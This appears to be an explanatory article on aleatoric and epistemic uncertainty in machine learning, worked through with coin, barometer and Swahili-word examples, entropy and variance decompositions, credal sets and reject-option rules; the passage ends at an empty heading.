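# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning

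## What aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are the two kinds of uncertainty that statisticians, risk analysts and machine-learning researchers most often distinguish in a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge in the person or model making the prediction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, introduce the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, which is aleatoric, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, which is epistemic for someone who doesn't know the word.

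A person who speaks no Swahili may reasonably answer 50:50 when asked whether a coin will land heads or tails, and again when asked whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary settles the second question (the word means head), but no reference can settle the first. Someone could weigh the coin, toss it ten thousand times, become certain that it is fair, and still be at 50:50 about the next toss. That remaining doubt is aleatoric uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about an outcome that remains when the predictor fully knows the process producing it, relative to a chosen description of the situation. The doubt about "kichwa" is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge about the process or the answer. Total uncertainty is all the uncertainty in a prediction, whatever its source.

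Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the chosen description. "A fair coin, tossed in the ordinary way" leaves the result open, but if the description also gave the exact force, spin and height of the toss, a physicist could in principle work out how the coin will land. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about a die. If nothing about the throw is measured, all the uncertainty is aleatoric, and if every relevant physical quantity is measured, none of it is. The classification also depends on when the question is asked. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of a review of American guidance on earthquake hazard, observes that the uncertainty about a coin flip is all aleatoric beforehand and becomes epistemic once the coin has landed but nobody has looked. The amount of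 uncertainty is the same at both moments. This is one reason to be careful with the popular shorthand that epistemic uncertainty is "reducible" and aleatoric uncertainty is not.

Weather forecasting is closer to what machine-learning systems do. In an example that Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow from Kull and Flach, one forecaster is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, while another puts it at 20% but is unsure of that figure because she has little data. The first has only aleatoric uncertainty, because she knows the odds. The second also has epistemic uncertainty, because she doubts her estimate. Even if she learned the true probability, she still couldn't be sure whether it would rain tomorrow unless that probability was 0% or 100%.

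Most practical questions mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector that sometimes raises false alarms. Analysts may not know how often it does so, but they can find out by testing. Once they know the rate, they still cannot say whether a false alarm will come on a given day.

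### Where the terms come from

"Aleatoric" goes back to the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Both words described probability before they described uncertainty. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the classic account in *The Emergence of Probability* (2006), a book that first appeared in 1975 and that puts the birth of probability in the decade around 1660, the years of Pascal's wager and of Huygens's first printed textbook on the subject. The historian of science Lorraine Daston explains the puzzle behind the book in a review essay, Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*. The one word "probability" can mean a degree of belief (the epistemic sense) or a statistical frequency (the aleatory sense), and the standard mathematics fits either. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap suggested calling them probability₁ and probability₂, with little success.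 People go on mixing the two, meteorologists included. By Daston's count, "a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow" could mean any of four things:

- the forecaster is 70% certain of rain;
- it rained on 70% of similar days in the past;
- it will rain for 70% of the period;
- 70% of well-informed meteorologists expect rain.

The second comes closest to the official meaning.

Risk analysts then adopted the words to classify the uncertainties in their models. Gruber and colleagues trace the division of total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part to Hora (1996) and to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's engineering paper *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009). That paper calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. The label therefore depends on the modeller's judgement,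 as earthquake analysts had already found. The earthquake review points out that one analyst can treat future quakes as striking at random across a region, while another can model individual faults whose number, position and stress are unknown. The total uncertainty is about the same, but the second analyst will report far more of it as epistemic.

Machine learning researchers adopted the terms late. An early use is in *Reliable Classification* (Senge, Bösner and colleagues, 2014), written by computer scientists and family-medicine researchers with medical diagnosis in mind. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) did much to establish the terms in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Kendall and Gal trained a network to label what each pixel of a street scene shows, and mapped both kinds of uncertainty across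 the image. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and for things far from the camera, where the image itself gives poor information. Epistemic uncertainty was high on pixels that were hard for the network to interpret. In one case where the network missed a footpath, epistemic uncertainty rose there but aleatoric uncertainty did not.

Kendall and Gal defined aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which enough data will eliminate. Their definition of epistemic uncertainty is narrower than the one risk analysts used. For Hora, as Gruber and colleagues recount, the missing knowledge could be expert judgement, an unmeasured variable or the right type of model. Once researchers began to assume that a neural network is flexible enough to represent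 the truth, only the parameters remained unknown, and more training data became the only way to reduce epistemic uncertainty.

The terms are now widely used but often criticized. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an essay from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, found nearly one new preprint a day in 2024 with both words in its title or abstract, and listed nine schools of thought on what they mean, some of which contradict each other. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) also finds existing discussions incoherent and suggests that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers care about. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, calls the terms useful to know but ambiguous.

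### The vocabulary of learning from examples

Nearly all of this literature concerns supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns to make predictions from past cases with known answers. For example, a town might try to predict rain using only a barometer whose needle points to low, middling or high. Each morning's reading is an input, and the label is 1 if rain falls by evening and 0 if it doesn't. The town's log of past readings and labels is the training data.

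A hypothesis is one candidate rule that maps an input to a prediction, for instance "10% chance of rain if the needle is at high, 65% otherwise". The learner chooses among a set of such rules, the hypothesis space, which somebody has fixed in advance. In this town the programmer has been stingy and allows only rules of that form, with one number for high and one number for everything else. (Many writers say "model" for a single hypothesis, others for the whole space, and a good deal of confusion follows.)

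Choosing a hypothesis requires a loss, which is a penalty for each wrong or partly wrong prediction. One example is the squared difference between forecast and label. A forecast of 80% has a loss of 0.04 if it rains, since (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and 0.64 if it stays dry. Standard training picks the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on the training data, which is called empirical risk minimisation. If the log holds 20 mornings on which the needle was at low or middling, and rain followed on 11 of them, the forecast with the lowest average loss for those mornings is 11/20, so the learner predicts 55%. The town wants a low loss on future mornings, but the log gives only an estimate of that loss.

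A learner can also spread its belief over several rules instead of picking one. The posterior is the probability distribution over hypotheses after the learner has taken the data into account. Suppose the learner considers only two figures for the chance of rain on those low or middling mornings, 50% and 65%, and starts out finding them equally plausible. After 11 wet mornings out of 20, Bayes' rule (which multiplies each starting belief by how probable the hypothesis makes the data, then rescales the results to sum to 1) gives a posterior of about 58% on the first figure and 42% on the second, so the data have barely separated them. After 200 mornings with 130 wet ones, more than 99.9% of the posterior is on the 65% rule. If one of the two candidates is right, the learner now has almost no epistemic uncertainty, but it still cannot tell whether it will rain today.

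Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For an outcome with probabilities *p*, it is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, an 80% chance of rain about 0.72 bits, a 10% chance about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome zero. The formula depends only on the probabilities, so the coin toss and the "kichwa" question both have an entropy of one bit for someone who knows no Swahili.

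### Three gaps between a prediction and the outcome

Hüllermeier and Waegeman tie these definitions to specific steps in learning. They describe three gaps, one between each item and the next in this sequence: the actual outcome, the best possible prediction for a given input, the best hypothesis in the hypothesis space, and the hypothesis the learner produces.

To see the gaps in the barometer town, suppose the true chance of rain is 80% when the needle is at low, 50% at middling and 10% at high. The learner can never look up these chances. Low and middling mornings are equally common. Now consider a morning with the needle at low.

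| Predictor | Chance of rain it gives | Expected loss on such a morning |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible prediction | 80% | 0.1600 |
| Best hypothesis available | 65% | 0.1825 |
| Hypothesis learned from 20 mornings | 55% | 0.2225 |

**From the outcome to the best possible prediction.** A forecast of 80% is the best that anybody could make from the barometer alone, but one such day in five stays dry. This results in a loss of 0.16, which no other prediction from the same reading can reduce. The gap between the outcome and the best possible prediction is aleatoric uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty statistically as the variance of the label given the input, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and epistemic uncertainty as everything else.

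**From the best possible prediction to the best hypothesis available.** The programmer's rules cannot distinguish low from middling, so the best of them gives the average of 80% and 50%, which is 65%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the term "model uncertainty" for uncertainty about whether the hypothesis space contains the right kind of rule.

**Approximation uncertainty** concerns the gap between the best hypothesis available and the one learned. The log was short and happened to cover a slightly dry period, so the learner arrived at 55% instead of 65%. The size of this uncertainty depends on the amount and quality of the data.

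Model uncertainty and approximation uncertainty are both epistemic, since both concern what the learner does not know about the best possible prediction, but they have different remedies. More data reduces approximation uncertainty, so the learned figure will settle towards 65% as the log grows. Moving it to 80% requires reducing model uncertainty, which means changing the rules the learner may choose from. Replacing the barometer with a better instrument, by contrast, changes the input and with it the best possible prediction.

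The differences of 15 and 10 points are errors, which can be calculated only because the example gives the true chances. A real learner has only its own 55% estimate and the log, and its epistemic uncertainty is about how far the 55% is from the truth and in which direction. On a particular input, the learned estimate can by chance be more accurate than the "best" hypothesis, which is best only on average. When the needle is at middling, for example, the learned 55% is closer to the true 50%.

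The literature offers far more on the second epistemic gap than on the first. Capturing model uncertainty properly would require weighing whole hypothesis spaces against each other, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman do not think is feasible in practice. Most methods instead assume that the right rule is somewhere in the chosen space. This assumption looks fairly safe for neural networks, since a large network can represent an enormous range of rules and could easily separate low from middling. Gruber and colleagues reject this defence, arguing that it works only if every relevant feature of the situation is available and measured without error, which is not the case in many applications.

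Authors use different names for these uncertainties. Kendall and Gal use "model uncertainty" for epistemic uncertainty in general, while Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it only for uncertainty about the choice of hypothesis space. Gruber and colleagues prefer "estimation uncertainty" for the gap between the best available hypothesis and the learned one, because statisticians already use "approximation error" for the other epistemic gap, between the best possible prediction and the best available hypothesis.

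## Why one probability cannot show both kinds, and when that matters

A learner that spreads its belief over several hypotheses usually still has to average their predictions into a single forecast. In the barometer town, the posterior after 20 mornings was about 58% on a 50% chance of rain and 42% on a 65% chance, which averages to a forecast of about 56%. A neighbour with decades of records might give the same forecast because she is certain that the true chance is 56%. Someone who hears only the number cannot tell whose forecast it is, although another month of mornings could easily change the learner's forecast and would hardly change hers.

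### Three routes to one half

Hüllermeier and Waegeman make this point with two coins, and their Swahili question supplies a third case. The predictor answers 50:50 to each of these:

- Will this coin land heads, given that the predictor knows it is fair?
- Will this coin land heads, given that the predictor has never seen it and finds every bias from 0% to 100% heads equally plausible?
- Does "kichwa" mean head, given that the predictor knows no Swahili?

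Distinguishing the fair coin, the unknown coin and the kichwa question requires describing the uncertainty about the probability itself. Let θ be the probability that the answer is "heads" (or "head" for kichwa). A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over θ. For the fair coin, it puts all its weight on θ = 1/2. For the unknown coin, it spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 1. For kichwa, it puts half its weight on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1, because the word either means "head" or doesn't.

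A posterior over hypotheses yields a second-order distribution for every input, since each hypothesis gives a probability and the posterior gives its weight (neural networks can only approximate this). Averaging this distribution keeps its mean, which is 1/2 in all three cases, but discards its shape. Reporting only one probability amounts to treating it as exact, so *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns a predictor that does this an epistemic uncertainty of zero.

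### Splitting the total

With the whole second-order distribution in hand, a standard identity from information theory divides the uncertainty in two:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Total entropy is the entropy of the averaged forecast. Expected entropy is the entropy that would remain if the predictor knew the correct θ, averaged over the possible values of θ. Machine-learning researchers use it to measure aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is total entropy minus expected entropy, or the number of bits by which learning θ would, on average, reduce the entropy of the outcome. It is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty.

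The total is 1 bit in all three cases, because the forecast is always 50:50. For the fair coin, θ can only be 1/2, which leaves an entropy of 1 bit, so the split is 1 + 0. For kichwa, θ is 0 or 1, and either value would leave no entropy, so the split is 0 + 1. For the unknown coin, averaging the entropy −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂ (1 − θ) evenly over θ from 0 to 1 gives 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, and the remaining 0.28 bits are mutual information.

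Variance splits in the same way. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the outcome is the average of θ(1 − θ), which is the aleatoric term, plus the variance of θ, which is the epistemic term. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for classification. For the unknown coin, the average of θ is 1/2 and the average of θ² is 1/3, so the aleatoric term is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and the epistemic term is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Their sum is the total variance, 1/4.

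If the predictor tosses the unknown coin ten times and gets five heads and five tails, the forecast for the next toss is still one half and the total variance is still 1/4. But updating by Bayes' rule concentrates the second-order distribution around one half, so the variance is now 3/13 aleatoric and 1/52 epistemic. (After *n* heads and *n* tails the epistemic term is 1/(4(2*n* + 3)), which is 1/412 for fifty of each.) In bits, the aleatoric term has risen from 0.72 to about 0.94 and the epistemic term has fallen from 0.28 to about 0.06. The tosses have removed most of the predictor's epistemic uncertainty without changing the forecast.

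Entropy and variance are two instances of one idea, which Sale and colleagues describe for predictions in general. For a given loss, total uncertainty is the lowest expected loss the predictor can achieve with its present beliefs. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if the predictor were told θ before each prediction. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, which is the extra loss from not knowing θ. Squared error gives the variance formula. Logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, gives the entropy formula. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) derive the same difference from regret, the gap between a learned predictor's loss and that of a predictor that knows the true distribution.

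A third, simpler loss is 1 for each wrong guess of heads or tails and 0 otherwise. Someone who knew the unknown coin's bias would guess the more likely side and be wrong a quarter of the time on average, while someone who didn't know it would be wrong half the time.

| Aleatoric + epistemic | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Chance of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 + 0 | 1/4 + 0 | 1/2 + 0 |
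| Unknown coin | 0.72 + 0.28 | 1/6 + 1/12 | 1/4 + 1/4 |
| "Kichwa" | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1/4 | 0 + 1/2 |

All three measures agree on the fair coin and kichwa, but for the unknown coin the epistemic share is 28%, 33% or 50%, depending on the loss. Bickford-Smith and colleagues conclude that the measure of uncertainty should depend on the decision at hand and how serious each possible mistake would be, so two people with the same beliefs may have good reason to use different measures.

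### The objection to mutual information

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that a predictor who gives every bias equal weight knows as little as possible about the coin, so a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum. Mutual information is only 0.28 bits in this case, which classes most of the uncertainty as aleatoric. It reaches its maximum when the predictor knows that the coin always lands on the same side but considers both sides equally likely, even though this predictor knows something important about the coin. The paper concludes that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance, because it is large when the hypotheses contradict one another and small when many of them are close to the average.

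Wimmer and colleagues accept the arithmetic. The 0.28 bits measures how much knowing the bias would help predict the next toss, and it wouldn't help much, because most biases leave the toss fairly uncertain (a coin that lands heads 70% of the time still has an entropy of 0.88 bits). The disagreement is over whether "epistemic uncertainty" should refer to doubt about the toss or doubt about the coin. The low figure is useful to someone deciding whether to investigate the coin before predicting one toss, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to know how much a model has learned about its subject.

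Sale and colleagues acknowledge that the demand to count an even spread as maximal ignorance is open to dispute. Variance doesn't meet it either, since it gives the unknown coin 1/12 and kichwa 1/4. Two of the critics have since relaxed it. The axioms that Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026, *SIPTA Summer School*) presented to students of imprecise probability require only total uncertainty, not epistemic uncertainty, to be highest for the even spread.

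Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when the range of plausible biases merely shifts. Suppose one predictor places a coin's bias θ between 30% and 70%, and another places it between 45% and 85%. The two estimates are equally precise, but the paper gives their mutual information as 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Working out the integrals gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the effect is real but small in this example. Mutual information rises further as the range approaches 0% or 100%, reaching 0.068 bits for a range of 60% to 100%. The variance of θ is 1/75 for all three ranges, which is an advantage of using variance instead.

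A more serious problem is that the figure for aleatoric uncertainty is a guess as long as the predictor has epistemic uncertainty. The 0.72 bits are an average over all the coins this might be. The actual coin has one bias, and its true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 bits (two heads) to 1 bit (fair). Chau and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sequence beginning 116, 304, 194, 341, 224, in which each number is the remainder when the previous one is multiplied by 237 and divided by 971. Someone who knows the rule has no uncertainty about the next number. Anyone else would probably take the numbers for random and class all their uncertainty about the next one as aleatoric.

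The same thing happens with trained models. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on growing shares of several datasets, from 1% of the examples to all of them. In three of their four comparisons, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty started high and then fell. A sound estimate would not have done this, because the noise in the data stayed the same. Bickford-Smith and colleagues therefore treat both terms as estimates of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove and how much would remain. Endless tosses of the unknown coin would not reduce the entropy of the next toss if the coin were fair, but would reduce it by the full bit if the coin had two heads. The predictor's 0.28 bits is the average reduction across such possibilities, and it may be far from the reduction for the actual coin.

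### Sets of candidates

Some of these difficulties come from using a probability distribution to represent ignorance. Probabilities must sum to 1, so a predictor can give weight to another possibility only by taking it from the rest. A distribution that is even under one description of the problem can also be uneven under another. Suppose we know only that a cube's side is between 1 and 2 cm. Spreading belief evenly over the side gives a 50% chance that it is under 1.5 cm. Spreading belief evenly over the volume, from 1 to 8 cm³, gives the same event a 34% chance. The two distributions disagree even though both are meant to represent the same ignorance about the cube.

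A set avoids this because it records only which candidates remain possible. The oldest version in machine learning is the version space, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe as a simplified, logical counterpart of Bayesian learning. It assumes that the input fully determines the right answer, that the training labels contain no errors and that the hypothesis space contains the right rule. The learner starts with every hypothesis and removes each one that gets a training example wrong. For a new input, it returns every answer that the remaining hypotheses give. Adding a candidate to the set always means knowing less, and the uncertainty is commonly measured as the logarithm of the number of candidates, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit for the two meanings of "kichwa".

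A version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with the data, can represent uncertainty about whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, but not about the toss of a fair coin. Every hypothesis in it gives a definite answer, so all its uncertainty is epistemic, and two tosses with the same description but different outcomes would eliminate every hypothesis. A version space also depends heavily on the choice of hypothesis space. In one of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's figures, positive examples lie inside an unknown rectangle. If its sides must be parallel to the axes, all the rectangles consistent with the data give the same label to each of two new points. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, the labels of both points become uncertain.

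A credal set is a set of probability distributions, so it can represent chance. A fair coin gets the single probability 1/2, and a wholly unknown coin gets every probability from 0 to 1. Chau and colleagues recommend measuring total uncertainty by the highest entropy of any distribution in the set, and epistemic uncertainty by a generalised count of possible outcomes. For the unknown coin, both measures equal 1 bit, the maximum that Wimmer and colleagues wanted. But subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty then gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even though the coin may well be fair. Chau and colleagues state that no additive split for credal sets gives three well-behaved measures, and that measures obtained by subtraction have performed rather poorly in practice.

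Credal sets also lose information that a second-order distribution keeps. Researchers commonly add every mixture of a set's members to the set. For kichwa, the members are 0 and 1, so adding their mixtures gives every probability from 0 to 1. This is also the set for the unknown coin, so the set no longer distinguishes a fixed but unknown answer from an unknown chance.

A set also doesn't show which of its members are more plausible. After five heads and five tails, a 1% chance of heads is very implausible but still possible, so removing impossible hypotheses would rule out only coins with two identical sides. Chau and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to keep every hypothesis that makes the data at least some fixed fraction as probable as the best hypothesis does, though someone has to choose that fraction. With a fraction of one tenth, ten evenly divided tosses narrow the chance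 of heads to between about 20% and 80%, and a hundred narrow it to between 39% and 61%.

Acting on a set of probabilities is also difficult. Averaging them gives a single probability again, which no longer separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Choosing the action with the best worst case is cautious, sometimes absurdly so. Another criterion accepts any forecast that would be best under at least one probability in the set. For well-designed losses, this permits every forecast in the set, so it doesn't help someone who has to choose one.

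### When the source is irrelevant

Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a common Bayesian argument that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty doesn't matter to someone who simply has to decide. Suppose a bet pays *a* if a coin lands heads and *b* if it lands tails. If the probability of heads is θ, the expected payoff is θ*a* + (1 − θ)*b*. This is linear in θ, so averaging it over a second-order distribution gives the same result as plugging in the mean of θ, however spread out the distribution is. Risk aversion doesn't change this, because it only changes the values of *a* and *b*. Anyone who must bet once, now, on a single outcome should therefore treat the fair coin, the unknown coin and kichwa the same way.

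One way to resist is to judge bets by their worst case instead of averaging. Someone whose credal set for the unknown coin's probability of heads runs from 0 to 1 would then pay up to 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the fair coin lands heads, but nothing for the same ticket on the unknown coin. But if she judges tickets one at a time, she will also refuse a heads ticket and a tails ticket on the unknown coin at 0.40 each, even though the pair costs 0.80 and is certain to pay 1. Bayesians see this kind of result as a good reason to keep averaging.

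Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply by questioning the premise that people must decide immediately, without disputing the averaging. People can often wait, ask somebody or learn more first. Suppose a right answer pays 1, a wrong one pays nothing, and consulting the best available authority costs 0.1. Guessing the meaning of "kichwa" has an expected payoff of 0.5, while looking it up guarantees 0.9 after the fee. Guessing the fair coin also has an expected payoff of 0.5, but even the best expert can do no better, so consulting her reduces the expected payoff to 0.4. For the unknown coin, an adviser who knows the bias raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.75, so the expected payoff after the fee is 0.65.

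Decision theorists call the improvement before subtracting the fee the value of information. It is 0.5 for kichwa, 0.25 for the unknown coin and 0 for the fair one. These are the epistemic terms in the last column of the table above. Epistemic uncertainty, when measured with the right loss, is the most that anyone should pay to find out how the process works. After five heads and five tails, knowing the unknown coin's bias would be worth about 0.11, barely more than the fee.

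Actual evidence is usually less helpful than a perfect adviser. One trial toss of the unknown coin raises the chance of a right guess from 1/2 to 2/3, if the predictor bets on whichever side came up. A second trial toss doesn't raise that chance further. If it agrees with the first, the bet stays the same, and if it differs, both bets are equally good. The second toss gives information about the coin but can't improve the bet. This is why Bickford-Smith and colleagues insist on asking how much particular new data would reduce the expected loss in a particular decision, and why they think less of any general-purpose epistemic score.

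A strict Bayesian can accept this reply, since the value of information is part of Bayesian decision theory. But she must concede that she needs more than the probability of the next outcome. To value a trial toss, she must know how much its result would change the probability of heads on the later toss, and that differs between the two coins. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 11 for the unknown one. The probabilities of combined events therefore reflect the distinction, which is lost only when a forecaster reports one outcome at a time.

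### Whether the reject option needs the distinction

The source of uncertainty doesn't matter for the reject option on its own, which lets a model decline to predict and hand the case to someone else, although Hüllermeier and Waegeman list it among the situations where the source does matter. The engineer C. K. Chow published the classic rule for this option in 1970. It assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer and *c* to a refusal. If the likeliest answer has probability *p*, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the model should refuse whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *c*. With two possible answers and *c* = 0.2, that means refusing whenever the probability of "yes" is between 20% and 80%. The fair coin, the unknown coin and kichwa all have a probability of 50%, so under Chow's rule the model should refuse all three.

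The rule for refusing to predict needs at most one probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with *c* = 0.2, a model only has to determine whether the probability is above 80%, not whether it is 88% or 96%. The rule keeps the same form when data are scarce. In Franc and Paplham's Bayesian version, the model averages over its posterior and refuses when total uncertainty exceeds the penalty for refusing. Experiments often use total uncertainty too. Sale and colleagues had an ensemble of five networks classify small photographs, then discarded the predictions with the highest total uncertainty. Accuracy on the remaining predictions rose along much the same curve whether they measured total uncertainty by entropy or by variance.

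Whether total uncertainty is the right guide therefore depends on whether the price *c* is fixed, and that depends on what happens to a case after the model refuses it. If refusing means declining a bet or throwing away a suspect component, the price is the same whatever caused the doubt, and total uncertainty is the right guide. If the case goes to a person, the price is her fee plus the chance that she gets it wrong. With a fee of 0.1 and a person who knows everything that can be known about the process, referring kichwa costs 0.1, referring the unknown coin costs 0.35 and referring the fair coin costs 0.6. Guessing costs 0.5 in each case, so the model should refer kichwa and the unknown coin but guess on the fair coin.

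One could describe this as Chow's rule with a threshold that varies from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rule in that form. But someone has to supply the threshold, and it depends on how much information the fallback has that the model lacks. Franc and Paplham build an estimate of this into the rule. Their model abstains when its expected regret exceeds a fixed threshold, so it responds to epistemic uncertainty alone.

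The two approaches can give nearly opposite results. In Franc and Paplham's running example, the outcome follows a straight line plus noise. Most inputs fall near zero, but the noise is weakest around −8 and grows with distance from there. A predictor that uses the true distribution, with a loss of 1 for abstaining, predicts only for inputs between about −12.7 and −3.3, where fewer than one input in a thousand falls. A model trained on ten examples that abstains when epistemic uncertainty is high predicts near zero, where it has data, even though the outcomes there are noisy, and abstains farther from those examples.

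Using regret as the test assumes that the fallback knows the process perfectly and sees exactly what the model sees, and either assumption may be false. A doctor trained on the same few cases may be as ignorant as the model, in which case referral gains nothing, however high the epistemic uncertainty. Another doctor may be able to order a blood test, which adds to the description of the case and so reduces uncertainty that was aleatoric for a model with only the scan. A hospital that uses abstention as a safety measure therefore needs to know what its own fallback can find out, which neither component of the model's uncertainty measures.

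The distinction also matters when a refused case comes back with a label the model can learn from. If ten people are going to ask what "kichwa" means, one look-up at 0.1 secures all ten right answers. Finding out how the fair coin landed doesn't help with the next toss, so a learner that sent off every 50:50 case for labelling would waste much of its budget on cases like the coin. Active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled, provides some evidence for this. Bickford-Smith and colleagues found that choosing by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy was the better estimate of how far uncertainty would fall in the long run. They suggest that mutual information does well because it tracks what the model will learn about its parameters from the next few labels.

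The estimate *p* may also be wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only for someone who knows the probabilities exactly, which nobody does in practice. If a coin lands heads three times in three tosses, empirical risk minimisation puts the chance of heads at 100%, so Chow's rule would never refuse to predict. Averaging over the coin's possible biases, with a uniform prior, gives 80%, and with a penalty of 0.1 for refusing, Chow's rule now refuses. Proper averaging fixes this error without separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

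But the average depends on the starting beliefs. A predictor who began by suspecting heavily biased coins could reasonably arrive at 97% from the same three tosses, and would answer. If no one can say which starting beliefs are right, it helps to know how much the probability depends on them. If we keep every bias that makes the three heads at least a tenth as probable as the best-fitting bias does, the chance of heads ranges from 46% to 100%, and a cautious user who saw that range would refuse to answer. Similarly, *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) uses a hypothesis test, rather than a plain estimate of the chance of error, to decide whether that chance is low enough for the model to answer.

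## What it means for uncertainty to be reducible

Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove, and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that remains no matter how much data there is. This definition works for the unknown coin because every extra toss comes from the same coin and the predictor learns only the result of each toss. It works less well when a predictor can measure something new, or when it needs to know about something that the additional data doesn't cover.

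### The physics of a coin toss

A tossed coin obeys Newton's laws, so the way it leaves the hand determines how it lands. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) describes Joseph Keller's 1986 analysis of an idealised coin that has no thickness, starts heads up, spins end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. The result depends only on its upward speed *u* and its rate of spin. The coin is in the air for 2*u*/*g* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and it lands heads up if the number of turns it makes in that time is within a quarter of a whole number. At 2 metres per second and 20 turns per second, it makes about 8.2 turns and lands heads. At the same speed and 21 turns per second, it makes about 8.6 turns and lands tails.

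As the spin increases, bands of heads and tails alternate. At around 20 turns per second, the width of each band is about 6% of the spin rate, so someone who knew the speed exactly and the spin to within 1% could usually call the toss. If the thrower doubles both speed and spin, the bands shrink to about 1.5%, and the same measurement is no longer precise enough to predict the result. Keller proved that the coin becomes exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin.

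An ordinary coin toss is random because the thrower's hand never repeats a motion exactly. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers build a mechanical flipper, and Texas Public Radio's *The not so random coin toss* (2004) reports that a coin launched in exactly the same way landed in exactly the same way. The outcome is much harder to predict if the coin bounces. *Chaotic dynamics of a bouncing coin* (Kim, 2016) cites simulations in which a slight change in the starting velocity leads to a very different outcome, although the motion is still completely deterministic.

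Even a crude observation helps a little. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery argued that people make a coin wobble as they flip it, so that it spends more of its flight with the starting side up and should land that way about 51% of the time. To test this, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, had 48 people flip coins 350,757 times and catch them in the hand. The coins landed on their starting side in 50.8% of flips, and heads came up in 50.0%. The flippers differed considerably, with individual rates from 48.7% to 60.1%, and their bias tended to fade with practice. The same toss therefore has a different amount of uncertainty for people who know different things about it:

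| What the predictor knows | Chance of the likelier side | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| It is an ordinary coin | 50.0% | 1.0000 |
| Which side faced up before the toss | 50.8% | 0.9998 |
| That side, and that the most biased of the 48 is flipping | 60.1% | 0.97 |
| The exact launch | 100% | 0 |

Each row gives the correct aleatoric uncertainty for its own description of the toss. Knowing the starting side reduces the uncertainty by only a tiny fraction of a bit, but someone who bet $1 on that side at even odds in each of a thousand tosses would expect a net gain of about $15.

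If "reducible" means that some conceivable measurement would remove the uncertainty, then all the uncertainty in a coin toss is reducible, as is probably most of what hospitals and insurers treat as chance, and almost nothing is left to call aleatoric. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen avoid this by classifying uncertainties only within a model that an engineer has already chosen. According to the ICLR Blogposts essay by Kirchhof and colleagues, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen treat the label as a way for the modeller to tell others which uncertainties he or she intends to reduce. A physicist who plans to reduce the uncertainty by filming the launch can therefore correctly call it epistemic, while a referee about to toss the same coin can correctly call it aleatoric.

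The labels aren't arbitrary, though. Once the referee chooses a description, the long-run frequency of heads among tosses that fit it is a fact, and a referee who puts it at 60% is wrong.

### Adding a feature

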